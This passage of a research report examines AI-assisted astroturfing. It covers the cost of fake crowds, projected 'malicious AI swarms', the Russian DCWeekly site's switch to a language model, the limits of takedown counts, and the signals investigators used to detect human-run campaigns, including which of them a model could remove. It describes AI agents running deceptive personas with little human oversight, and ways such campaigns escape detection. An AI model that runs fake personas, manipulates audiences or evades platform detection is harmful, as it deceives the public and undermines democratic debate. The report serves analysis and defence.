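At the Cambridge index's average prices, verifying 10,000 accounts would cost about $1,000, or $1 for each one that worked, which is far less than the wages of 63 people. The Chinese campaign was apparently an experiment, and officials gave few details. If the Iranian campaign was as small as Meta counted, IntelEye probably accounts for a large part of the "thousands" of AI-run accounts in the headlines. The evidence that software can run a thousand accounts is fairly good, but much of it comes from a company that says it was running a test.

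### Swarms

Schroeder and colleagues, whose *Science* paper appeared eight months before the Times investigation, expect operations to go much further. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. Each of the known cases has some of them:

| Property | Closest documented case |
|---|---|
| Lasting identities and memory | The MEK's agent kept memory files, but people reviewed its work |
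| Shared goals with varied tone and content | The Israeli "Mother-Child" accounts wrote different comments to promote the same Pages |
| Real-time adaptation to engagement, platforms and people | The cloned Telegram account answered real contacts, but no case shows agents changing tactics as likes came in |
| Little human oversight | The Bangladeshi scripts and IntelEye's agents |
| Presence on several platforms | The agents in the Times investigation |

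Schroeder and colleagues document elements of a swarm, but not a swarm itself. They cite laboratory studies in which language models shifted deeply held beliefs, and deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. They also cite "Pravda", a pro-Kremlin network that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, apparently so that AI developers will collect them as training data. A swarm would vary what it writes, while a deepfake is a single piece of content and Pravda publishes duplicates.

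The paper's other claims are projections, worded with "could" and "may". One adversary could operate thousands of personas and update their message from a central point. Agents could map a social network, find communities open to a message, and win followers with appeals in the local slang. They may run millions of small tests to compare how people respond to different versions, then spread the most effective ones faster than any human team. They could also stay in a community for years and gradually change how its members talk. The paper presents the resulting harms to democracy as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms are designed and what they reward.

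The Times investigation has since provided some evidence for one part of this projection, agents that open and run accounts. The parts about infiltration and learning remain undocumented, and they depend on accounts that last. Nine out of ten of IntelEye's accounts didn't work, and X removed 82% of the fake accounts in the NATO centre's test within five weeks. An agent can't spend years in a community if the platform deletes its account in a month, though a carefully built persona might last longer than a bulk-bought one.

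AI agents may need very little instruction to coordinate. Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, built a simulated social network in which some AI agents pursued a campaign and others played ordinary users. In the first version, the campaign agents had only a common goal. In the second, they also knew which other agents were on their side, and in the third, they discussed and voted on a strategy. As the agents became more organised, they amplified one another more, their messages grew more alike and their hashtags spread faster. Telling them who their teammates were produced nearly as much coordination as having them discuss and vote.

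The audience in that experiment was also made up of models, so it can't show whether people would notice the campaign or believe it. Simulated accounts also don't need phone numbers. The practical saving may be modest, because an organiser who controls every account can already coordinate them with a simple script. However, the agents could replace the person who decides each day which post to support and what to say about it.

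### Who can now afford one?

Musser's model deals with the cost of each extra post. The cases above also concern the cost of starting at all. Suppose an organiser values a campaign of n posts at V dollars. The campaign is worth running if

V > F + cn,

where c is the cost per post and F is what the organiser must pay however few posts there are, such as a minimum staff, someone to supervise them and a place to work. Cheap text lowers c. Scripts and AI agents lower F.

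Four commenters and a curator would cost about $2,200 a month at Cyber Front Z's pay of about $440 each, assuming the curator earned no more than the others. A local party branch with $1,000 a month to spend couldn't hire all five. One volunteer with a script like the Bangladeshi operator's could run a campaign using some accounts, a few dollars' worth of text and their own time, with no staff who might talk to a reporter.

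In January 2023, researchers at CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory predicted that language models would bring more actors into influence operations and lead to more outsourcing, according to Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*. The many examples of outsourcing include the Istanbul company behind the Malaysian platform and a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites. Meta also found that freelancers in France and Spain were probably working for Russians who wanted to hide their part in a campaign aimed at French-speaking Africa.

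There is less evidence that AI has brought in new operators. Those in Gaibandha, Bangladesh, and in Kenya look like the small players the forecast described, but nobody knows whether they would have done the same work by hand. The Kenyan marketer easily could have, but the Bangladeshi operator would have found it much harder because he or she produced illustrated videos as well as text.

Large organisations have less reason to shrink. Their staff do jobs that models can't, and government offices, as Musser pointed out, may have little incentive to cut them. They may use the time saved to cover more languages or targets, as the Iranian users did when they worked in six languages and planned for 20. Some do cut staff, though. Anthropic describes a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs and once had many teams of analysts. It is now a single office that produces thousands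 of investigations a month with an AI assistant. The unit reads about people and doesn't impersonate them, so the example may not apply to fake crowds, but it shows that a state security bureaucracy will sometimes cut staff when software can do their work.

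## Has the volume of astroturfing measurably grown?

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, January 2023), cited in the previous section for its forecast of more operators and more outsourcing, also predicted that campaigns would grow as software took over the writing. The researchers drew on an October 2021 workshop with 30 experts. They expected expensive tactics, such as chatting with targets one at a time, to become affordable. They also expected foreign operators to write more convincingly and investigators to find it harder to spot them by looking for copied text. The researchers called their task "inherently speculative" and were highly confident only that propagandists would find language models useful.

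If campaigns grow but also become harder to find, as predicted, the number that investigators catch may stay level or fall, so a count of exposed campaigns is a poor test of the forecast. The best evidence so far comes from a single website whose entire output researchers could copy.

### A Russian news site before and after AI

DCWeekly.org posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Most of its articles were filler that made the site look genuine enough to carry more than a dozen fabricated stories, largely about corruption in Ukraine. In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub exposed it as part of a Russian operation. Shortly before that, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues had downloaded every post on the site for *Generative propaganda* (2025). The site ran on WordPress, which numbers posts automatically, and the numbering suggested that only a handful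 were missing. The researchers analysed the 22,889 articles published from April to November 2023.

The operators switched to a language model on 20 September. Until then they had copied articles word for word, largely from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and the Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and replaced the source's name with DCWeekly's. From that day, web searches for phrases from the articles found no matches. The researchers could still trace many of the articles to a source, because both versions had the same facts, quotations and images and were published on the same day. The sources were now mostly Fox News and Russian state media.

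The operators also left some of the model's own notes in the articles. An article from the first day carried a notice that it had been "generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model" and did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News. Later notes contained references to instructions to be cynical about NATO or to favour Republicans. Others gave the reasons a story had scored 75 for importance, so the operators probably used a model to help choose articles as well as rewrite them.

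After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period earlier in the year. Wack and colleagues don't give daily figures in the main text, but the total implies roughly 65 to 80 articles a day in the earlier period and 160 to 195 after the switch. The exact numbers depend on how much the site published in the two months before the switch, when it had slowed down considerably.

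That lull complicates the study's main statistical test, a regression discontinuity design. The method fits one trend to the weekly number of articles before a cut-off date and another to the weeks after it, then measures the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. If nothing else changed then, the gap is the effect of the switch to AI. At DCWeekly the gap was statistically significant. But suppose the site normally published 75 articles a day, slowed to 25 over the summer, and then published 180 with AI. The gap would look like a sevenfold rise, although output was only 2.4 times its normal level. Wack and colleagues therefore rely mainly on the comparison with the busier months.

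Nobody outside the operation knows why it slowed down. The operators may have been building the new system, in which case adopting AI caused the lull. Or they may have run short of money or staff and then received more of both, which could explain both the AI and the extra articles. The paper acknowledges that other internal changes could have coincided with the switch.

It is also not obvious why a language model would have raised output. The site had not been paying anyone to write these articles, and copying a story from RT is cheaper than having a model rewrite it. A simple script could have copied twice as many. Most likely, the operators had been short of suitable stories. Before the switch they depended on a few highly partisan sites, which published a limited number of articles on a limited range of subjects. A model could give a Fox News report the desired slant or translate a Russian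 one, which gave the operators far more material. Automatic scoring may also have removed the need to choose stories by hand. DCWeekly is therefore weak evidence for the savings on paid writers that Musser calculated.

The paper's measure of breadth needs similar care. Wack and colleagues used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together into topics (28 in this case) and estimates how much of each article belongs to each one. They then calculated the entropy of every article,

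H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the article on topic i. With natural logarithms, an article entirely about one topic scores 0, one split evenly between two topics scores 0.69, and one spread evenly over all 28 scores 3.33. The average rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it. It also rose for every other number of topics they tried, from 4 to 48.

However, this average measures the mix of topics within each article, not across the site. A site that published 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score 0. The change in sources is better evidence that DCWeekly broadened its coverage. A separate program scored its confidence that an article mentioned guns, and the average rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for American domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39. Hamas's attack on Israel on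 7 October explains some of the move to foreign news, but the increases for guns and crime remained after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The operators may have wanted these subjects, or the scoring may have favoured dramatic stories.

DCWeekly is only one site, and the researchers could date its switch to a language model so well because its operators were careless. It was also a fake newspaper, so publishing 180 articles a day didn't make it look as if many people agreed. The study does show that a real propaganda operation published much more after it adopted a language model, and a survey found that its articles were about as persuasive as before. The operation probably grew further after it was exposed, when similar sites appeared, posing as news outlets in other American cities, but the study doesn't count their articles.

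### More operations use AI

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, records cases of what it calls foreign information manipulation and interference. For the year to November 2023, EEAS (2024) described the use of AI as "minimal but attention-grabbing". EEAS (2026) counted 41 incidents involving AI in 2024 and 147 in 2025, an increase of 259%. Those 147 were 27% of all incidents in 2025.

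Meta reported an even higher share in August 2026, finding some form of generative AI in every influence network its report described. It called this a meaningful change from even twelve months earlier. An AI-made profile photo was enough for a network to count, while the most extensive uses were automated systems such as the Israeli commenting network described in the previous section.

These figures measure how many operations have adopted AI, and adoption can rise while volume stays the same. If an operator who posts 50 comments a day by hand starts producing the same number with a model, the share of operations using AI goes up but the number of fake comments doesn't. The EU's figure also covers cloned voices, images, videos and automated distribution, so it can't show how much text came from language models. Analysts can often recognise a clumsy AI video, but a well-written comment may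 give them no reason to suspect a model.

Such statistics also get distorted as people repeat them. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, wrote in the foreword to the 2026 report that the use of AI had "increased exponentially", but figures for two years can't show an exponential trend. *russia and China Stepping up Hybrid Pressure on the EU's Information Space* (2026), from Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, then reported that all 540 incidents in 2025 had involved AI, three times as many as the 180 in 2024. The EEAS had counted 147 incidents involving AI in 2025 and 41 in 2024.

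An operation's volume can also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Doppelganger, the Russian campaign run by the Social Design Agency, stopped posting on Meta's platforms for more than a month from late January 2026. It came back in March with the same tactics, aimed at Hungary before its election, and returned to France and Germany in late May. It mainly ran advertisements with a few words over an image, which need hardly any writing. Volume would have shown a large increase between February and April, and if the operators had adopted a new model in March, the increase could easily have been attributed to the model.

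### What platforms have removed

Meta has published its takedowns of coordinated inauthentic behaviour for longer than most platforms. An unofficial compilation, the *META CIB & Threat Dashboard*, lists 214 operations from 71 of the company's reports. Counted by year, and without six operations that it lists twice in 2022, it gives this series:

| Year | Operations listed |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 |
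| 2019 | 28 |
| 2020 | 61 |
| 2021 | 45 |
| 2022 | 13 |
| 2023 | 16 |
| 2024 | 20 |
| 2025 | 17 |

The number of reported operations peaked in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, and has changed little since that release. The first half of 2026 looks busier. Meta's August report, which mostly covers those months, describes nine operations plus at least three networks linked to the organisations behind Doppelganger. If the second half is similar, the year's total will be about 24, the most since 2021 but well under half the 2020 figure.

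Most of the fall since 2020 was in domestic operations. The compilation labels 33 of that year's 61 operations as domestic, compared with six in 2023 and six in 2024. Local parties, businesses and officials ran many of the earlier ones, in countries such as Georgia, Mexico and Ukraine. Goldstein and colleagues expected cheap text to attract small and varied operators like these, so either they have not come to Facebook in large numbers or Meta no longer reports them. The second explanation is plausible because Meta has narrowed its definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour since 2020.

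The compilation is also rough. It lists no operations for August to October 2021, although Meta's index of its threat reports includes monthly reports for September and October of that year. It attributes 36 operations to Russia and 24 to Iran, while Meta's totals, which cover about six more months, are 53 and 41. It lists one Bolivian operation's advertising costs as at least $150,000 in one row and at least $1.1 million in another. Most of the missing operations seem to be older, so a corrected series would probably fall even more steeply after 2021.

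X's August 2026 figure of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts is the only recent one from that platform, and it is far larger than any in Meta's reports on influence operations. DiResta points out that X has explained only what about 200 of the accounts were doing, which was posting about data centres and electricity prices. It hasn't said whether those 200 belonged to a dedicated campaign or to a much larger spam operation. She describes the announcement as the company's first public takedown in years, so the increase in X's disclosed numbers shows only that it has started publishing them again.

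OpenAI may also have reported part of this network. Its *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026), published on 1 June, described ChatGPT accounts, probably Chinese, that wrote posts against data centres in the voices of Americans from many backgrounds. DiResta thinks some of the accounts behind the posts were among those X announced nearly three months later. Adding up the two companies' disclosures could therefore count the same operation twice.

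Google and TikTok also report what they remove, but in different units. Google's bulletins mostly count closed YouTube channels, so one large spam network can dominate a quarter's total. TikTok lists each network with its accounts and followers. Adding these figures to Meta's count of operations would produce a total with no clear meaning.

Whether the EU's counts show growth appears to depend on the unit. The EEAS investigated 750 incidents in the twelve months to November 2023 and 540 in 2025, a fall of 28%. But the number of channels involved (websites and social media accounts, groups and pages) rose from about 4,000 to 10,500, or from about five to 19 per incident. The increase per incident could be because AI has made it easy to run more accounts or because analysts have become better at tracing connected accounts.

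The EEAS warns against reading trends into its data. The 2024 report describes its evidence as illustrative, covering only a limited part of what the operators do, and the 2026 report calls its data a selective sample. In 2025, 88% of the content it recorded was on X. The EEAS says this is partly because fake accounts are easy to create there, but also because X's data is easier to obtain than that of other platforms, most of which restrict access. The incidents include articles from official state media, which are propaganda but not astroturfing, and exclude all domestic and commercial campaigns.

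None of these series shows clear growth in the number of operations since language models became widely available, but the share of operations that use AI has risen steeply.

### Why takedown counts cannot settle the question

Suppose N operations ran on a platform in a given year, and the company found and published a share d of them. The published number is then

N × d.

Meta reported 61 operations in 2020 and 17 in 2025, but the real number could have fallen or risen. If the company reported half of all operations in both years, the real number fell from 122 to 34. If it reported half in 2020 and a tenth in 2025, the real number rose from 122 to 170. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart because they see only the reported counts.

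The series does make the boldest claims harder to believe. For the number of operations to have grown tenfold between 2020 and 2025, the published share would have had to fall about 36-fold, for example from one in two to one in 72. Such a fall is conceivable for small automated networks that nobody notices, but much less likely for large ones. The series also doesn't measure how much each operation posted, and a language model could multiply the comments from an existing network without increasing the number of networks.

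The share of astroturfing that gets published has probably fallen, partly because platforms seem to put less effort into finding it, although nobody knows by how much. The peak in 2020 may partly reflect how hard Facebook was looking before that year's American election. Platforms once shared leads with one another, but DiResta recalls that by early 2024 The Washington Post was reporting that X had largely stopped taking part. Her colleagues at Stanford found that dozens of accounts Meta had already identified, including 81 linked to China, were still active on X.

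Better fakes would also lower the share, though Meta disputes that this is happening on a large scale. It says it found all the networks in its August report through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, which are difficult to disguise completely even with AI. But the report covers only networks that Meta caught, so it can't show how many Meta missed.

The measured volume of astroturfing can rise or fall depending on how operations are defined. Meta described Doppelganger as a single high-volume operation until its organisers divided their work into smaller campaigns aimed at Armenia, Moldova, the United States and others. A count of networks would go up even if the same people were publishing the same number of posts. Meta also removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts created in Pakistan, which it thinks someone was ageing for later use, and reported them under fraud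 and scams. If the buyers had turned out to be political consultants, the same accounts could have made 2026 a record year for influence operations.

Platforms now disclose less about these networks. Meta published monthly reports on them in 2021. According to a later version of its index, Meta then reported quarterly until May 2025 and has reported about every six months since. Twitter used to release the posts it removed so that outsiders could examine them. The Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations between 2019 and 2024, before it closed under what DiResta describes as political pressure. In August 2024, Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers used to search public posts on Facebook and Instagram.

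Twitter's releases were especially useful because researchers could count the posts in them. On 26 October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, it gave researchers 705,864 tweets from three Chinese and three Iranian networks that had targeted the American midterm elections, or about 118,000 per network. ChatGPT came out five weeks later. Researchers therefore have a fairly good baseline for the period before most operators could easily use a language model, but nothing from X since then to compare it with. The detection study that Schoch and colleagues built on Twitter's earlier releases would be impossible to repeat for 2026.

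### What data would settle it

A random sample would avoid most of these problems. A platform could choose comments at random every year, investigate the accounts behind them, and publish the share that belonged to a hidden campaign. Meta already uses a random sample for other kinds of content. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts the estimated share of Facebook views that go to violent and graphic content at 0.15% to 0.16%, down from 0.19% to 0.20%. Meta publishes no such estimate for coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

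Suppose 1% of comments under political posts came from fake crowds. Investigators who examined 10,000 comments would find about 100 fake ones, give or take 20. If the share had doubled a year later, they would find about 200, a clear increase. But a rise from 1% to 1.1% would be too small to distinguish from sampling variation. If only one comment in 10,000 were fake, the sample would contain about one, and the investigators would need a sample hundreds of times larger or have to focus on likely targets, such as elections.

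Such a survey would cost more than the existing ones. Reviewers can recognise a violent video by watching it, but identifying a fake supporter would require login records, device details and links to other accounts, which only the platform has. The method would also have to stay the same from year to year. Meta reports that the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% because it had improved its reviewers' training and changed how they labelled samples. Better training for reviewers looking for astroturfing could produce a similar false increase.

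Two teams that searched independently could estimate the total number of operations, including those both missed. If one finds 40, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, then the second team caught 30% of the first team's operations. If it also caught 30% of all operations, there were about 100. King and colleagues used the same reasoning when they compared the Chinese government accounts they found on Weibo with the ones mentioned in the leaked emails. If the teams exchange tips or look in the same places, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Two teams that both look for copied text would also miss the same AI-written campaigns.

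To find out whether AI caused an increase, researchers would need to repeat the DCWeekly study on many operations, including some that didn't adopt a model. If sites that adopted AI published 2.4 times as many articles as before, while similar sites without it published 1.5 times as many, perhaps because a war had broken out, AI would account for a 1.6-fold increase. Researchers would also need a more reliable source for adoption dates than notes left in articles by mistake. Goldstein and colleagues observed that a platform will struggle to tell whether a campaign uses a language model unless the model's developer helps. OpenAI and Anthropic know when the accounts they ban started using their models, and platforms know how much those operators posted before and after. Combining these records would show how output changed after adoption, but only for operators who used a company's model and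 were caught.

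## How were human-run campaigns detected?

Before language models, people had to write the posts, and platforms and researchers found many campaigns because paid writers get bored, take shortcuts and stop work in the evening. Organisers left other clues by giving everyone the same instructions, acquiring accounts in bulk and often putting the staff in one office. A language model can replace the writers, but somebody still has to direct the campaign, so the clues left by organisers may remain even if those left by writers disappear.

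### Why paid workers cut corners

In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when one party pays another to do a job but can't see how hard the other is working. Schoch and colleagues apply this idea to astroturfing, where close supervision is expensive. They expected workers to copy text instead of writing it, create accounts that resemble one another, and post only while somebody is watching, usually during office hours.

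Commenters at Cyber Front Z had a strong incentive to paste ready-made text. Writing a shift's 200 comments took them eight to ten hours. If pasting each one took 15 seconds, they could post the same number in 50 minutes. Curators could spot pasted text in the screenshots, but they couldn't tell from them whether an account had a believable history.

Most of the staff wrote their own comments, but one account posted the same English comment four times in three minutes, apparently after copying it from pro-Ukrainian users. Meta suspected sabotage, though a worker rushing to meet the quota might also have pasted whatever comment was available.

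Shirking may not fully explain the copied text. An organiser could catch copying with a very simple program, so where it went on for years, the organiser probably tolerated it. Some organisers had clients to impress with large numbers of posts. Others may have had one person use software to post from dozens of accounts, in which case nobody was shirking. Schoch and colleagues had no data on pay or supervision, so they could not tell these explanations apart. Their detection method works in every case, because the copied posts look the same.

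### Linking accounts that post together

Most earlier research on detection examined accounts one at a time and looked for signs of automation. Schoch and colleagues instead looked for pairs of accounts that did the same thing at almost the same time. They drew a link between two accounts in either of these cases:

- **Co-tweeting:** both accounts post the same original text within one minute of each other.
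- **Co-retweeting:** both accounts repost the same message within one minute of each other, and this happens at least ten times.

Reposting needs the stricter rule because many people share a popular message soon after it appears, while two strangers rarely write the same sentence in the same minute. The researchers left out accounts with ten tweets or fewer and counted any remaining account with at least one link as detected.

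Suppose four accounts, Ann, Ben, Cara and Dev, all complain about electricity prices:

| What happens | Link? |
|---|---|
| Ann posts a sentence at 10:00:05 and Ben posts the same words at 10:00:40 | Yes, they are 35 seconds apart |
| Ben and Cara repost the same message within a minute of each other 12 times | Yes |
| Cara and Dev do the same three times | No, fewer than ten |
| Dev posts Ann's sentence at 3 p.m. | No, nearly five hours later |

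Ann, Ben and Cara now form a network, although Ann and Cara have never done anything at the same time. Dev has no links, so the method treats Dev as an ordinary user. An eight-hour window would link Dev to Ann and Ben, and the method would flag all four. Dev could be a lazy employee or a genuine person who liked Ann's sentence and copied it, so researchers risk missing an employee with the shorter window and flagging a genuine person with the longer one.

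Of the methods tried, linking accounts that repost one another produced the most false positives, especially among ordinary Venezuelan users, because people often share posts they like without anyone telling them to. This method also requires an investigator to know some of the campaign's accounts already.

### Results from 46 campaigns

In October 2018 Twitter began releasing the tweets of accounts it had removed for taking part in hidden campaigns. Schoch and colleagues used everything released up to February 2021 and added the South Korean secret service's campaign, which Twitter had missed. They analysed the 33 of these 46 campaigns that had at least 50,000 tweets. With a one-minute window, the method detected 74% of a campaign's accounts on average. It detected more than 80% of the Internet Research Agency's accounts aimed at the United States, while flagging about 1% of ordinary American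 users.

To measure false positives, the researchers compared the fake accounts with ordinary users. A random sample from all of Twitter would have made the test too easy, because many users hardly tweet, and people who tweet in different languages and time zones rarely post the same thing at once. The researchers therefore built two samples for each of six audiences in four campaigns: the Russian agency's work in the United States, Germany and Russia; a Chinese campaign against the Hong Kong protests; one that praised Venezuela's government; and the South Korean one. In the first sample, they matched each fake account with a user in the target country who tweeted about as often. In the second, the matched users had also used the campaign's hashtags during the same days, so they were the people the campaign was imitating.

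The fake accounts formed large networks, while ordinary users in both samples formed small clusters or none. Even the Russian agency's American accounts, some posing as Black Lives Matter activists and others as Trump supporters, belonged to one network. For example, accounts posing as black gun owners and accounts posing as Black Lives Matter activists both used the hashtag #OscarsSoWhite. Longer time windows caught more fake accounts, and false positives rose substantially only when the window was far longer. The researchers suggest a limit of just under eight hours, because staff often seem to get their instructions once a day.

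Campaign accounts also followed a working schedule, posting heavily during the day, while ordinary users were more active in the evening. Activity fell on Saturdays and Sundays in campaigns from countries with a Christian background, and on Fridays in campaigns from Muslim-majority countries such as Iran. Groups of accounts also became active or inactive at the same times. Because many genuine users tweet from work, the researchers treated office-hours activity only as supporting evidence.

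### How far to trust the figures

Because genuine users usually outnumber fake ones, even a false positive rate of 1% can mean that most flagged accounts are genuine. If 1,000 campaign accounts joined a debate among 100,000 genuine users, the method would flag 800 campaign accounts and 1,000 genuine users at the rates for the American case. The false positive rate could also rise in a larger pool, because a user is flagged for matching any other account. Each comparison sample was only as large as the campaign, and in a pool ten times as large, each user has ten times as many chances of matching someone. Investigators can reduce false positives by ignoring small clusters, though clusters of genuine users would also grow in a larger pool.

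Genuine activists coordinate too. Schoch and colleagues tested their method on the German vaccination campaign #allesindenArm and found about as much co-tweeting and co-retweeting as among ordinary users. That is reassuring, but it is only one campaign, and its supporters wrote personal messages. If a movement asked its members to post the same sentence at the same time, the method would flag them. It would correctly detect coordination, but an investigator would have to establish separately whether they were hiding who had organised them.

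The list of fake accounts also came almost entirely from Twitter. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) analysed 84,262 accounts and about 120 million tweets from these releases, and explicitly assumes that everything a listed account did was part of an operation. Twitter said it could reliably tie the accounts to a government or a state-linked actor, so the data contain little information about fake crowds that companies or local politicians pay for. Campaigns that nobody caught are missing altogether, so the 74% is an average for campaigns that investigators had already found. More careful campaigns might have left fewer links.

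The results would also be circular if Twitter had found the accounts by searching for copied text. Twitter kept its methods secret, but it released the accounts of an Iranian campaign in batches several months apart, even though accounts in different batches had co-tweeted. A search for co-tweeting would probably have found them together. *It's not easy to spot disinformation on Twitter* (GESIS, 2019), the same researchers' article on eight campaigns, also concludes that Twitter did not seem to have looked for co-tweeting. The South Korean campaign offers an independent check because its account names came from the secret service's own laptops.

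A later test was less favourable to a related method. Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, used 32 campaigns from Twitter's data, with equal numbers of fake and ordinary accounts. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged accounts that were fake with the share of fake accounts that were flagged, and has a maximum of 1. A method that looks for accounts reposting the same or very similar sets of messages averaged 0.53 and scored zero in nine campaigns. Flagging every account would have scored about 0.67. Unlike the method in the 2022 study, this one has no one-minute rule and ignores original posts, so the result doesn't contradict that study. It suggests that shared reposts alone are a poor guide, and that copied original text may have accounted for much of the detection in the earlier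 study.

Ariyarathne and colleagues did better, averaging 0.88, by measuring how much each account's behaviour changed from one session to the next. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways. But their program classified each account by comparing it with others in the same campaign already known to be fake or genuine, so an investigator would need to have found part of the campaign first. Schoch and colleagues' method, by contrast, needs no known examples.

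### Clues in the accounts themselves

Co-tweeting would have missed most of Cyber Front Z's work, because its staff wrote different comments. Its accounts gave themselves away in other ways.

Bad English was one sign that posts came from a campaign. In May 2022, a pro-Russian campaign's Telegram channel gave followers a sentence to post under the accounts of Finland's prime minister, Sanna Marin: "Stop support ukrainian nazi, Sanna!" Better English would have cost more. The Internet Research Agency, for example, paid its American department double. Operators can be careless about names too. Meta thinks a program generated the Hindi names on 575,000 dormant scam accounts from Pakistan. One name was a string of repeated, unpronounceable consonants, roughly like "SSSSS KKKKK" to an English speaker. A fake crowd with such names would be just as easy to spot.

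Operators also save effort by using thin biographies and stolen photographs, since a daily life like the one invented for "Natalya Drozdova" takes time to write. Cyber Front Z's accounts were so basic that Meta called them interchangeable. Most accounts in the Israeli firm Mind Force's network, which targeted Angola, Nigeria and Gaza, used pictures copied from elsewhere on the internet. An investigator who searches for such a picture may find its real owner. But even in 2022, before ChatGPT, other accounts in the network had faces that software had probably generated, which cost little and have no original to find.

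Some operators bought or recycled old accounts, because an account with followers is more useful than a new one and gaining followers takes months. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2020) describes a troll account that was first named "Pen_Air". Under the name "Blacks4DTrump", it grew from 1,200 followers to 9,000. Eleven months later its operator deleted all its tweets and renamed it "southlonestar2", posing as an American with far-right, anti-Islamist views. In Turkey, an account that posed as an attractive young woman and posted romantic quotations reached 40,000 followers before someone sold it on an underground forum. The buyer used it to attack a pro-opposition organisation during the 2015 elections.

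To find more of these accounts, Elmas and colleagues trained a program on old snapshots of Twitter profiles from the Internet Archive. It flagged about 106,000 accounts that might have been repurposed. Repurposing was more common after an account had been inactive and its old tweets had been deleted. The flagged accounts were not necessarily all astroturfers, because people also repurpose accounts for fraud or harmless hobbies.

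Careless operators who bought existing accounts left the old posts in place. Michigan Public (2023) reports that Spamouflage, a large Chinese influence operation, appeared to have bought Facebook Pages from spammers in Vietnam and Bangladesh. One Page had carried lingerie advertisements in Chinese, then abruptly switched to English posts about riots in Kazakhstan.

The amount each person could write also limited how much a campaign could post. Meta estimated that several dozen people ran Cyber Front Z's 1,037 Instagram accounts. If there were 40 people, each had about 26 accounts but could type in only one at a time. At the quota of 200 comments per shift, they could produce at most 8,000 comments a day for all of Instagram.

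Their posting also followed a working day, starting slowly in the morning and surging towards the end, possibly because people were rushing to meet their quotas. Meta had seen similar working days at troll farms in Albania and Nicaragua, with a clearer dip at lunchtime. All three networks worked seven days a week, so an investigator looking for quiet weekends would have missed them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes Meta describing similar shifts at Spamouflage, with breaks for lunch and supper on Beijing time and a last burst of posting in the evening.

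Finally, organisers tend to create accounts in bursts. Batches of Cyber Front Z's accounts were created in Russia in early March 2022, around the time the group started hiring, and it got others from account farms abroad. Making a hundred accounts at once takes less work than making them one by one over a year, and new staff need accounts on their first day. As a result, accounts that supposedly belong to unrelated people all join the platform in the same week.

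### Which clues came from the cost of labour?

Several of these clues exist because human work is expensive, but others come from one organisation running many accounts and would remain even if the writing were free.

| Clue | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Copied text | Writing takes time |
| Language errors | Fluent writers cost more |
| Bare profiles and stolen photographs | Inventing a person takes time |
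| Working hours and a rush before the end of the shift | People work paid shifts under supervision |
| Limited output per worker | People type slowly |
| Accounts that change topic or language | Followers take time to win, so operators reuse accounts |
| Bursts of new accounts | The organiser needs many accounts at once |
| Repeated reposting of the same messages in the same minute | Shared instructions, or one person running many accounts |
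| Several accounts on one device or internet address | Shared equipment |

Co-tweeting accounts post identical words at the same time. Reusing the words saves labour, while the shared timing comes from common instructions or from software that posts to several accounts at once. If an organiser gives each account its own wording, the co-tweeting links disappear even if the posts still appear in the same minute. The co-retweeting links remain, because a repost has no wording to change. Repurposing accounts also saves labour, but the work saved is building an audience, which easier writing doesn't automatically provide.

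Shared equipment can reveal that one operator runs several accounts, and it has little to do with the cost of writing. The Record describes an American indictment of the 912 Group, a Chinese police unit accused of running fake accounts. According to the indictment, several of the group's Facebook accounts defamed a prominent critic of the Chinese Communist Party living abroad while using the same device and the same internet address, which belonged to a provider in Texas. To avoid sharing equipment, an operator has to pay for a separate device and connection for every account.

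Anyone can see copied text, a stolen photograph or a lingerie Page that has switched to Kazakh politics, but normally only the platform can see devices and internet addresses. Outside investigators depend on the company or a court to release that data. Schoch and colleagues could work from tweets alone partly because the workers had copied so much of what they posted.

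## Which detection signals fail when a model writes the posts?

Copied text was the best clue outside researchers had for finding human-run campaigns, and it is also the easiest for a language model to remove. Researchers have struggled to measure how much harder this makes detection because nobody outside an operation has a full list of its accounts.

### Copied text

Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, got around this problem by inventing campaigns and hiding them among real messages. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025, then had a language model write for 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. Each fake channel published ten ordinary posts a day in the style of a real channel, plus one or four posts that pushed an invented claim, such as a rumour about a new humanitarian corridor. Because they had created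 the fake channels, the researchers knew which ones a detector should find.

Some campaigns pasted the same text everywhere, and others paraphrased it, restated it in each channel's own voice, or wrote half the posts in Russian and half in English. The researchers also varied the timing and whether the posts contained a link. They tried five detectors, each of which looked for pairs of channels that were similar in one way. The most sophisticated one converted posts into lists of numbers that are similar when the posts' meanings are similar, even in different languages.

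The results below are AUC scores, which give the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen fake channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Detector | Where it worked | Where it failed or weakened |
|---|---|---|
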